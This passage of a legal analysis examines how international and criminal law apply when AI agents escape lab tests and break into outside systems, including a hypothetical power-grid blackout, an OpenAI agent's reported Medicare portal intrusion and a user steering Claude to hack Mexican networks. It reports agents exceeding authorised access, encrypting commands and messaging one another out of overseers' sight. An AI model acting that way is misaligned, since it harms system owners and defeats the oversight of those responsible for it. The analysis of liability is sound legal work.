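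A could also repeat its argument about the voluntary norm on territory, that a private company cannot break international law. According to CCDCOE, however, the duty of due diligence covers private operations if their consequences are serious enough. Just Security likewise applies the duty to AI agents, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

### What did A know?

The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the full Corfu Channel ruling, makes it somewhat easier for B to prove its case. Control over a territory does not prove that a government knows everything that happens there, but the government cannot simply plead ignorance and may have to explain what it did to find out. Because the best evidence is usually inside the other state, the victim may rely on circumstantial evidence if it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

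That evidence was unusually good in Albania's case. Its forces had kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers. Whoever laid the mines worked within about 500 metres of the shore for at least two hours. When the court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past the coast on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it.

A lab's test is much harder to see from outside, so it matters a great deal whether a state can be in breach because it *should* have known about it. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Austria say it can, while New Zealand says any binding duty should require actual knowledge. Norway adds that a government is more likely to fall short if the operation used well-known, easily detected malware than if it used something sophisticated and new. By that standard, a state would be less likely to be in breach over an unreleased research model.

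B must also specify what A should have known about. A had never heard of this test, but it may well have known that labs were testing agents that could break into computers and that some of these agents had escaped. Just Security notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable. Since the summer of 2026, though, a government could foresee this type of accident even if it could not predict the victim. Ireland accepts that an identifiable risk can trigger a duty to prevent harm, but its formula refers to people who "intend" potentially harmful activities, so it does not cover accidents. B would do better to rely on the Trail Smelter line of authority.

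### What US oversight adds

The United States increased its scrutiny of its labs' AI models in June 2026. A 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also required them to design a voluntary framework in which a lab can give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable.

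Australia could draw little support from these events for a claim against the United States. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, Washington time, when the order was 16 days old and the framework did not yet exist. The order shows that the US government regarded hacking by advanced models as a national security matter, but not that anyone in government knew about a research run on the cost of skin medicines. Even the finished framework might not have covered that agent, because it provides for access before a model's release, and OpenAI had built this model for internal use.

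Such oversight could be important in the grid case if A had a similar scheme and its testers had found that the lab's model could break into industrial control systems. B would argue that A understood the hazard better than anyone except the lab. A would answer that testing a model's ability doesn't show whether the lab's network is secure. That was a fair answer before the Hugging Face intrusion, but after it, officials who knew that a model could attack a power grid had good reason to ask how the lab was containing it.

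B might struggle to prove any of this, because the test results would be secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the US framework itself is unpublished, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Corfu Channel would help B here, because a public order to test models for hacking ability is circumstantial evidence that A had the means to find out, and A would have to explain how it used them.

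### Could A have acted?

The Anthropic episode is better evidence of capacity than of knowledge. The government took two leading models out of public use ten days after an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, and that Axios reported on 8 July that the company had permission for a broad release. A government that can do this can presumably also get a lab to disconnect a hacking test from the internet.

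A might object that it could do so only informally. Restrictions on who may use a finished model do not control experiments inside the lab. The Center for American Progress also argues that the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable regulatory system. Estonia's version of due diligence covers only lawful and feasible measures, so A could argue that it had no lawful power to inspect the lab.

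This objection is weak because a state generally cannot excuse a breach of international law by pointing to gaps in its own law, and Pulp Mills includes adopting suitable rules in the duty to prevent harm. If A had no law on dangerous AI tests, that would be one of B's complaints.

Lack of capacity is a better defence for poor countries. The African Union and several European governments judge what a state owes by its technical and financial resources, so the home state of a leading lab can rarely use this defence. A can fairly say that it had no time to respond, since B's call came in the fourth hour of a six-hour blackout. B's case therefore depends on what A could have done before the test began.

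### Did A take reasonable care?

Austria compares a state's conduct with that of an average "good government" acting in good faith. Norway says that care should be proportional to the risk. For a lab testing an agent that can hack into industrial systems, a careful home state might require an isolated network, complete logs and a person on call who can stop the test. It might also carry out occasional inspections. These are ordinary measures. At least one was feasible, since OpenAI cut its research agents off from the live internet after the Australian breach.

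A's best reply is that nobody had agreed on these requirements. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ could check the mill against a European reference document on the best available techniques for making pulp. Governments have no equally accepted document on containing AI agents. Few had any binding rules on such tests in 2026, so A could plausibly say it was as careful as its peers. This defence will weaken if some home states start to regulate tests and others do not.

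A state can breach its duty of due diligence even if precautions would not have worked. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ held that Serbia was in breach whether or not its efforts would have saved anyone, but refused compensation because nobody had shown that they would have. A could likewise argue that precautions might have failed, since Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists and one of its own tests still led to trouble with GitHub. B could still prove that A was careless, but might have difficulty recovering its US$300 million.

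Reasonable care may also include a warning. Albania failed in its duty by telling nobody about the mines. As quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which it considered even more demanding in peace than in war. Governments disagree about how this applies to computers. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum, the Czech Republic says the duty of care "might" include it, and Italy says there is no general obligation to share information.

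If A's officials had learned that the agent was inside B's grid and said nothing, they would have been in much the same position as Albania. US officials are not known to have done this in the Medicare case. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came a month too late for the US government to prevent the intrusion in Australia. At most, Australia could argue that the US government should then have asked OpenAI about other victims and passed on the answer. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so asking might have brought the warning forward by about four weeks. Australia could reasonably make this a diplomatic complaint, but its legal claim would be weak because the harm was slight.

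A claim by Australia would also be hard to reconcile with its official position, which is that a state should act if it is *aware* of an internationally wrongful act committed from its territory and can end it. The intrusion ended long before either government is known to have heard of it.

### Does oversight create liability?

The Corfu Channel judgment could unfortunately discourage governments from looking for dangers. Albania's close watch over the strait helped to prove that it knew about the mines, and a government with no lookouts might have escaped liability. A home state's lawyers could likewise reason that a foreign state may later use what officials learn from testing a dangerous AI model against them, and that officials should avoid such tests so they can deny knowing about the risk.

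The risk is real under New Zealand's approach, which rewards ignorance. It is much smaller if a state is also responsible for what it should have known, because a government that refuses to examine its most powerful labs could then be liable too. Pulp Mills supports this view, since it treats supervising private operators as part of the duty. Oversight also gives A evidence that it took care. If an official tested the model, found it dangerous and ordered a safer test, A has probably met the standard even if the agent escaped.

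A home state is in the worst position when it knows of a risk and does nothing. A secret testing programme could put a government in that position if the results go to its intelligence agencies and nobody is responsible for acting on them. The US order provides for sharing results with developers "as appropriate" and for coordinating fixes to software flaws, but not for warning foreign governments. A home state that wants the legal benefit of oversight would be wise to provide for such warnings.

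### Proposals for a stricter rule

Because A has many ways to defend itself, some lawyers want to change the rule. In a 2018 article that CCDCOE cites, Luke Chircop proposed using due diligence as a standard of attribution. Under his proposal, if A failed to take care, the law would treat the harmful operation as A's own. B could then accuse A of violating its sovereignty, and would no longer have to separate the harm A's carelessness caused from the harm the lab caused.

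The proposal seems too harsh for accidents. A government that forgot to inspect a lab would be in the same legal position as one whose army had cut the power. If the damage were grave enough, B might claim a right of self-defence. France, which accepts a binding duty of due diligence, expressly rejects the use of force against a state merely because it failed to stop private attackers. The proposal would also make governments that now accept the duty more reluctant to do so, and the United States, which denies that the duty is binding, is unlikely to accept a stronger version.

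Walton (2017), in *Duties Owed*, suggests making states liable for the harm itself. The injured state would have to show damage above a certain level of severity and a causal link to the activity, but not a violation of international law. Walton notes that states have pursued such liability for damage from space objects, among other examples. In the grid case, B would not have to argue about what A knew or whether it was careful. However, Walton wrote about state-sponsored cyber attacks, so B would have to extend the idea to a private lab, and Walton concedes that liability without a wrongful act is controversial. It would make most sense as part of a treaty in which home states accept this liability in return for clear limits.

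### What the host state owes

C has the same duty as A, but it is easier to say what C must do. The Netherlands holds that it may ask another country to shut down servers that someone is using to attack it, even if nobody has established who is responsible. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the person behind an operation is in the country or is using its computers from abroad. Saying that the lab is foreign therefore doesn't help C.

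Until B calls, C has almost certainly done nothing wrong. Even governments that accept a binding duty generally reject an obligation to monitor all networks, and C could not have recognised one rented server among thousands. Once B's response team calls with an address, C knows about a specific harmful activity that is still in progress and can telephone the hosting company. If C promptly passes on B's request, it has probably done enough, even if the company is slow to act.

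If C refuses to investigate, most of the states that accept the duty would consider it in breach. Austria's official example is very similar. In it, a state is notified that hackers on its territory are attacking another country, but rejects the allegation and declines to investigate. Even the United States, which does not accept a general legal duty, says that a notified state "must take reasonable steps". B may therefore have a stronger claim against C for refusing to investigate, even though C had no part in the test, than against the home state that let the lab run it.

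## Whether a crime was committed, and which country may try it

B's police can investigate the lab and the engineers who ran the test without proving anything against A, because criminal law applies to individuals and, in many countries, to companies. But computer-crime laws mostly punish people who mean to break into a computer, and nobody at the lab meant to break into B's grid.

### The offences in the Budapest Convention

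The main treaty on computer crime is the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Around 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan, but China and Russia have not. Each party promises to create certain offences in its own law, since nobody can be convicted under the convention itself. Parties also promise to extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them, and to help each other gather evidence.

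Articles 2 to 6 contain the offences that matter for an intrusion.

| Article | What the law must punish | Did the agent do this in the grid case? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Illegal access | Entering all or part of a computer system | Yes |
| 3. Illegal interception | Capturing non-public transmissions by technical means | Only if it listened to network traffic, for example to get a login |
| 4. Data interference | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Yes, if it changed settings |
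| 5. System interference | Seriously hindering a computer system by entering or altering data | Arguably; the control software did what the agent told it to do |
| 6. Misuse of devices | Making or supplying tools or passwords meant for these offences | No; the article exempts tools for authorised testing |

Each offence requires a person to act "intentionally" and "without right". The second requirement is fairly easy to show here. A lab may attack its own test machines, but it had no permission to enter B's grid, just as OpenAI had no permission to enter the non-public part of the Medicare portal. Countries may also narrow Article 2, for example by requiring the intruder to have bypassed a security measure or had a dishonest purpose. OpenAI's search for a statistic about skin medicines would be hard to call dishonest.

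### Whose intention?

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the accused did the forbidden act and had the required mental element, meaning a state of mind such as intention or knowledge. In both test cases, the forbidden act is easy to identify but the mental element is missing.

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), says that an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor has to find the intent in the person or company that deployed the agent, which Hattie expects to be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

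A prosecutor might try to rely on transferred intent. If a man shoots at one person and hits another, many legal systems transfer his intention to the actual victim. OpenAI intended its models to break into computers during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but only into test machines that it was allowed to attack, so there was no guilty intention to transfer.

Another way to argue intent is that the lab knew what it was building. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that calling the Medicare agent "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous, because these models are programmed to overcome obstacles. Some legal systems treat a result as intended if the accused knew it was practically certain to follow. Under Australia's Criminal Code, for example, a person intends a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

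This argument is stronger than it looks because labs run their models so many times. If each training run has a one in 100 million chance of ending in a break-in, a lab that carries out two billion runs should expect about 20 break-ins, and its chance of having none is about one in 500 million. A lab that knew those figures would know it was going to break into somebody's computer. A court would probably still hesitate to convict, since the law concerns access to a particular computer and each run was almost certainly harmless. OpenAI also seems not to have known its own rate in June 2026, though labs that have since searched their records have a better idea of theirs.

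The case becomes much easier to prosecute if somebody finds out in time to intervene. If an engineer in the grid case reads the log, sees the agent inside B's control software and lets it continue, from then on a person knows about the unauthorised access and could stop it. In England, the House of Lords used similar reasoning in 1983 when it upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who had accidentally set fire to a mattress with a cigarette, woken to find it smouldering, and moved to another room.

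### Companies and poor supervision

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, on company liability, appears at first to suit a careless lab. It requires countries to hold a company liable if a person in a leading position commits one of the offences for the company's benefit, or if such a person's "lack of supervision or control" made an offence possible. The penalty can be criminal, civil or administrative, so countries that do not prosecute companies can fine them in other ways.

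But the rule on poor supervision still requires an offence by a human being. It covers a crime committed for the company's benefit "by a natural person acting under its authority", meaning an employee or other human representative. The convention's explanatory report uses the phrase "employee or agent", but its drafters in 2001 meant a human agent. Article 12 would apply if a lab's engineer hacked a competitor while the managers failed to supervise. If the lab's software does the same thing and no engineer intended it, there is no offence for the managers to have failed to prevent.

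The convention sets a minimum, though, and any party can go further in its own law.

### British, American and Australian law

National laws sometimes accept recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A lab that runs a hacking agent on a badly isolated network might well be reckless, but the difficulty is which risk the law requires it to have knowingly taken.

| Offence | What the accused must intend or know | What recklessness can cover |
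|---|---|---|
| Britain, Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intend to get access, and know that it is unauthorised | Nothing |
| Britain, section 3 | Know that the act is unauthorised | Impairing the computer |
| Britain, section 3ZA | Know that the act is unauthorised | Serious damage, including disrupted energy supplies |
| United States, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intend the unauthorised access | In one version of the offence, the resulting damage |
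| Australia, Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Intend the access, and know that it is unauthorised | Nothing |
| Australia, section 477.2 | Know that the change to data is unauthorised | Impairing the data or the computer |

In all three countries, prosecutors can prove recklessness instead of an intention to do damage, but they must still prove intention or knowledge about the intrusion itself. A burglar who breaks a window without caring whether the glass hurts somebody is reckless about the injury, but he still meant to break in.

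The wording of British law seems to fit AI agents. In section 3, doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", and the same is true in section 3ZA, which covers serious damage. The lab's engineer started the agent, so she plausibly caused its acts. The law firm HSF Kramer accepts that this wording may cover an autonomous agent, but points out that a prosecutor must still solve the main problem, which is to identify the human conduct to which the knowledge or recklessness attaches. In the firm's view, recklessness would not seem to apply if the human was unaware that any act against another party's computer would take place.

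Suppose the engineer believes there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent will escape, and starts the test anyway. She has taken a serious risk with other people's computers, but section 3ZA, which carries up to 14 years in prison for cutting off energy supplies, probably does not apply to her. The only act she knows about when she starts is an authorised test, and believing that an escape might happen is different from knowing that it will. Section 3ZA might apply if agents had escaped in all of her last three tests and she had avoided asking why, because English law can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it.

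Australian law also makes causation easy to prove. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and running the agent surely did. But Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, expects the fault element to be hard to prove when a model acts autonomously or outside its parameters.

Australia's federal Criminal Code might help a prosecutor more than these lawyers suggest. It allows a prosecutor to prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. A prosecutor could argue that a lab had such a culture if it rewarded agents for finding answers and didn't check how they found them. The case would be ambitious, because prosecutors have rarely used the provision and its drafters were thinking of managers who tolerated misconduct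 by staff. But the provision is the closest that existing Australian law comes to treating bad oversight of an agent as a guilty mind.

Ordinary criminal law may apply where computer-crime law does not. If a hospital patient in B died during the blackout, B could consider a charge such as manslaughter by gross negligence, which does not require that anyone intended to access a computer.

### The Mexican case

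This difficulty does not arise when a person deliberately uses an AI model to commit a crime. The user who told Claude to act as an elite hacker against Mexican government networks had chosen the victims and wanted the data. It makes no difference that Claude found the weaknesses and wrote the programs, because the law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper, such as a child sent to steal a purse, as the person who did it.

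According to the security firm Gambit's account, the user's conduct fits several of the convention's offences. Entering the networks was illegal access, and requesting programs to exploit them, with the intent to use those programs, was probably misuse of devices. Mexico's federal criminal code also punishes anyone who copies information from protected government computers without permission. The user's written instructions to get into the networks would make it hard to argue that the access was unintentional.

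Anthropic is in a different position because Article 11 of the Budapest Convention makes helping with a crime an offence only if the help is intentional, and a company does not intend to help a user who gets around its safeguards. Mexico has a strong case but no defendant, because nobody has publicly identified the user. In Australia's case, a company had admitted the facts, but there was no obvious charge to bring.

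### An American ruling on who "accesses" a website

American courts have started to decide who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop for users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity not to use its AI products in the store, and in March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

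On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. However advanced the assistant was, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI assistant. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

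The case was civil, but the same statute defines the crime, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The ruling may be worse for labs than it first appears. In the Medicare case, OpenAI set the task, ran the model and reached the portal through its own systems, not through a customer's browser. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using it, and a lab would find it awkward to argue in court that the agent accessed the portal but the company did not.

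That reasoning would settle who accessed the portal, but not whether they did so intentionally. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms have told clients that no court has considered how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. The Ninth Circuit said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray note that it left open whether the result would differ for an agent that is more autonomous or that contacts another company's servers directly. Both descriptions fit the agents in the Medicare and grid cases.

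### No prosecution in Australia

When Prime Minister Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". He said OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

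It did not come to that. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report of 10 November that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Schock (2026), in *Australien prüft Strafrecht für unsichere KI-Modelle*, adds that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary committee that it had received no formal complaint and was not investigating. (Schock's article misdates the intrusion to September, so it is not the most reliable source.)

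If so, no court has considered whether OpenAI committed an offence, and the outcome is not a finding that it did not. The decision is still understandable, because the harm was small, the company had reported itself, and a failed prosecution would have led every lab to believe that Australian law could not be enforced against it.

### The "failure to prevent" proposal

The government's rapid review recommended looking at a new offence. As quoted in Bot Mutiny, it would cover any company "responsible for developing" an AI model whose "harmful conduct" the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent. The review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of AI regulations. The government accepted the recommendation, but so far it has committed only to considering options.

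The idea of a "failure to prevent" offence comes from bribery law. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors knew. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024 and opened a consultation on one for modern slavery in August 2026, according to *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for 'failure to prevent' modern slavery* (Carolino, 2026).

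The AI version would go further than the bribery offence, which still requires a human to have paid a bribe. The proposed offence would require only harmful conduct by a model, so it would fill the gap that Article 12 leaves. Dynamic Business's *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has legislated liability on those terms.

Supporters mostly argue from incentives. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Geoff Webb, a computer scientist at Monash University quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), thinks developers will take appropriate care only if it is clear they will be accountable for the harm their systems cause. Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because AI companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine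 them enough". But the recommendation as worded is about companies, which can't be imprisoned, so a conviction would lead to another fine unless parliament also made executives liable.

Other experts doubt that criminal law is the right instrument. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), agrees that there is a gap but questions whether criminal law is equipped for AI behaviour that may be unpredictable. Michael Duffy of Monash expects difficulty proving fault and working out whether a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared them to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring a criminal charge. The government also wants to punish poor safety without discouraging investment,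 according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026).

Santow's division seems the most sensible. A regulator can impose a civil penalty on a lower standard of proof, and most accidents with agents will involve ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors could then bring criminal charges against a lab that knew its agents were escaping and carried on.

Much would also depend on how the law is worded. "Harmful conduct" would clearly cover the blackout, but Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the new law. "Reasonable steps" also needs to be defined. Chetan Arora, another Monash researcher, proposes that every agent should have written limits and should stop and report back as soon as a system denies it access. A court could check whether a lab had met those requirements more easily than whether it had been careful in general.

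The phrase "responsible for developing" is probably the weakest part. Read literally, it could expose Anthropic to prosecution for what the Mexican hacker did with Claude, and a Chinese company to prosecution for what a stranger did with a model he had downloaded. Yet it might not cover a testing firm that ran somebody else's model on a badly isolated network. An offence that applied to whoever ran the agent would fit accidents better.

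Like reporting laws, a criminal offence could make labs less willing to disclose incidents. If this offence had been law, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised the company to say less about the Medicare breach or to disclose it later. Carolino reports that the modern slavery consultation includes deferred prosecution agreements, under which a company avoids trial if it meets certain conditions. A similar agreement could reward a lab for reporting promptly.

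### Which country could prosecute

Even if its law makes the conduct a crime, a country needs jurisdiction, the legal authority to try the case. Article 22 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. Parties should also claim it over offences their nationals commit abroad, if the conduct is a crime where it took place, but they may opt out of this.

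An intrusion can take place in several countries at once. The convention's explanatory report says a state should have territorial jurisdiction if the attacked computer is there, even if the attacker is not. An older case rests on the same principle. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey tried the French officer of the watch for manslaughter. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, narrowly ruled that Turkey could do so because his conduct had taken effect on a Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but many countries still rely on the principle for other crimes. The case helps B claim jurisdiction even if the harm was unintended, since the officer had not meant to hurt anyone.

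| State | Why it could claim jurisdiction in the grid case | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| A (home) | The lab's staff set up and ran the test there, and many are probably its nationals | It may not want to prosecute an important company |
| B (harmed) | The grid's computers and the blackout were there | The suspects and most of the evidence are in A |
| C (host) | The agent ran on servers there | It suffered no harm and has little reason to spend money on a trial |

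Each of the three states could therefore prosecute if its own law made the conduct a crime. Article 22 requires them to consult, "where appropriate", about which is best placed to prosecute, but gives none of them priority. A trial in A would not automatically protect the engineers from a second trial in B, because the rule against trying someone twice generally applies only within one country.

B has the best claim to try the case, but the suspects are in A, so B would have to ask for extradition, the formal surrender of a person for trial. Under Article 24, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in both countries. This requirement, called dual criminality, means that A will not hand over its residents for something it does not consider a crime. B could charge an engineer with intentional hacking, which is an offence in both countries, but the facts don't support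 that charge. B could instead pass a "failure to prevent" law and charge her under that. The facts may fit the new offence, but A probably has no equivalent.

Australia would face the same problem with OpenAI's executives if it adopted the proposal before the United States did. It also could not apply the new offence to the June 2026 breach, because human rights law forbids punishing people for conduct that was not a crime at the time.

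Some countries refuse to extradite their own nationals. If the other state asks, the convention then requires them to submit the case to their own prosecutors, who may still decide not to bring charges. A company cannot be extradited. B could try the lab itself if B's law allows, and could collect a fine from any office or bank account the lab has in B. If the lab has neither, B would depend on A to enforce the fine, and countries seldom enforce one another's criminal penalties without a special agreement.

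Country A could also prosecute its own lab for harm done abroad. If A were the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably allow this, because it covers computers outside the country whose use affects American commerce or communications. A's prosecutors could seize the lab's records and question its staff without asking another country, so they are by far the most likely to succeed if they choose to prosecute. They would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

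### What the UN convention adds

The UN General Assembly adopted a wider treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and countries began to sign it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It does not appear to have had forty ratifications by December 2026, so it is probably not yet in force.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime's core hacking offences closely follow the Budapest Convention's. They also require a person to act intentionally and without right, so they leave the same gap when an AI agent acts without anyone directing it. The UN convention requires states to make companies liable for "participation" in the offences, but it has no equivalent of the Budapest rule on poor supervision. Its jurisdiction rules are a little broader, since they expressly allow a state to claim jurisdiction over an offence against one of its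 nationals or against the state itself. In a case like the Medicare breach, where the victim was a government agency, this would give Australia another basis for jurisdiction besides the territorial claim it already had.

The treaty's main advantage is the range of countries that may join it. China and Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention, but both signed this treaty in Hanoi. If A were China and both A and B had ratified the treaty, they would share a list of offences and a basis for extradition, though B would still need a suspect who had intended to gain access. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, so the treaty would not help in a case between the United States and China unless the United States joined later.

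## Obtaining the lab's records across the border

B needs the lab's records whether it wants to prosecute somebody, claim compensation or only prevent another blackout. The records are in A, where B's police have no authority, and the lab may delete some of them within weeks.

### The records an incident leaves

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How soon it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
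| The task and standing instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to attack, and what limits it had | The lab or an outside tester | When somebody clears out old test files |
| The transcript, including every command and reply | Each step, and often the model's stated reason for it | The lab; parts may survive on rented servers | At once for a server's memory, at the end of the rental for its disk |
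| Network logs | Where commands went, and when | The lab, hosting companies and the victim | Often after weeks or months |
| The model version and its settings | Which model ran, and with which safeguards off | The lab | When the lab deletes old versions |
| Staff messages | Who knew about a danger, and when | The lab | Within a day, if chats delete themselves |

The transcript is usually the most informative record. According to its account in Schneier, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from the agents' logs. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them.

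Such logs can also show how careful an agent was. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), whenever the agent sent the company's cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. In the grid case, a similar record might show whether the agent had worked out, before it opened the switches, that customers would lose power.

Settings and staff messages are better evidence of carelessness. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. The reasons are mostly in messages between staff. For years, Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default, even while it was defending antitrust lawsuits, and American judges later criticised it for this.

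A lab can also destroy evidence without meaning to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used. These steps were sensible, but the Hugging Face intrusion began five days later, and investigators lost the messages as evidence unless OpenAI kept copies.

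### Why a rerun may not reproduce the behaviour

If the transcript is gone, the lab could offer to repeat the test while B's experts watch, but the repeat may not reproduce what happened. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may take a different route the second time. The model may also have changed if it was still in training. The systems and files the agent encountered may be different too. Australia has closed the Medicare portal, and an agent at OpenAI today would not find the messages that earlier agents had left.

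Rare behaviour is especially hard to reproduce. If an agent breaks into an outside system in one run out of 10,000 and the lab repeats the test 1,000 times, there is still a 90 per cent chance that B's experts will see no break-in. Reruns without a break-in would therefore do little to clear the lab. A rerun in which the agent did break in would be more useful, because it would show that the agent could have done so without a secret order.

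### What a lab may offer

The quickest way to get the records is to ask the lab. US law restricts what companies may disclose about their customers' communications, but a lab is generally free under that law to share records of its own tests.

In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age reports that the company also offered "supporting evidence", but it is unclear what came with the 22 September briefing or whether officials received the original transcript.

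Australia had good reason to want the original record, because OpenAI's summaries were inconsistent about whether the model had taken credentials. The Guardian reported that the company had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny, but there is no evidence that this caused the inconsistency. Australia could have asked for the complete transcript, a list of the credentials and the time of each command. It could then have checked these against the portal's logs, if somebody had copied them before closing the portal.

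A harmed state can't realistically ask for all of a lab's records. OpenAI had its own AI models search about 50 petabytes of old records with around 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age. Sending that much data to Canberra would take 463 days, even over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. Australia would have to ask for particular runs and would need the lab's help to find them. It should also ask how the lab searched, since an AI model can miss relevant records.

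A lab that cooperates voluntarily can stop at any time. Sam Altman declined to appear before Australia's parliamentary inquiry and sent Jason Kwon instead (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A parliamentary committee has no practical way to make an executive travel from California.

### Treaties for obtaining criminal evidence

If the lab refuses, B can ask A to compel it, or in some cases send an order directly to a company in A.

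| Instrument | What it offers | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Preservation, then production of stored data | Hours or days to preserve; usually months to produce | In force, with around 80 parties |
| Its Second Additional Protocol | Faster access to customer details and connection records | 30 days for customer details requested directly | Needs five ratifications; only Serbia and Japan had ratified by mid-2025 |
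| US–Australia agreement under the CLOUD Act | Orders sent directly to service providers | No fixed deadline | In force since 31 January 2024 |
| EU e-evidence regulation | Orders to providers that serve EU customers | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In application since 18 August 2026; Denmark does not take part |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Much the same as the Budapest Convention | Untested | Probably not yet in force |

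Suppose A, B and C have all joined the Budapest Convention. B's police would first call A's contact in the convention's 24/7 network, which every party must staff, and ask A to preserve the lab's data. A must keep the data for at least 60 days to give B time to send a full request. B cannot read the data at this stage, but A has few grounds to refuse to preserve it. For hacking offences, A may not refuse merely because the conduct is not a crime in A, though it may refuse if it thinks the request threatens its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

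Preserving records may still be harder to arrange with a lab than with an ordinary internet company. The usual American power to require preservation covers businesses that provide communications or computing services to others. It clearly covers a hosting company, but it is less clear that it covers a lab's records of its own experiments.

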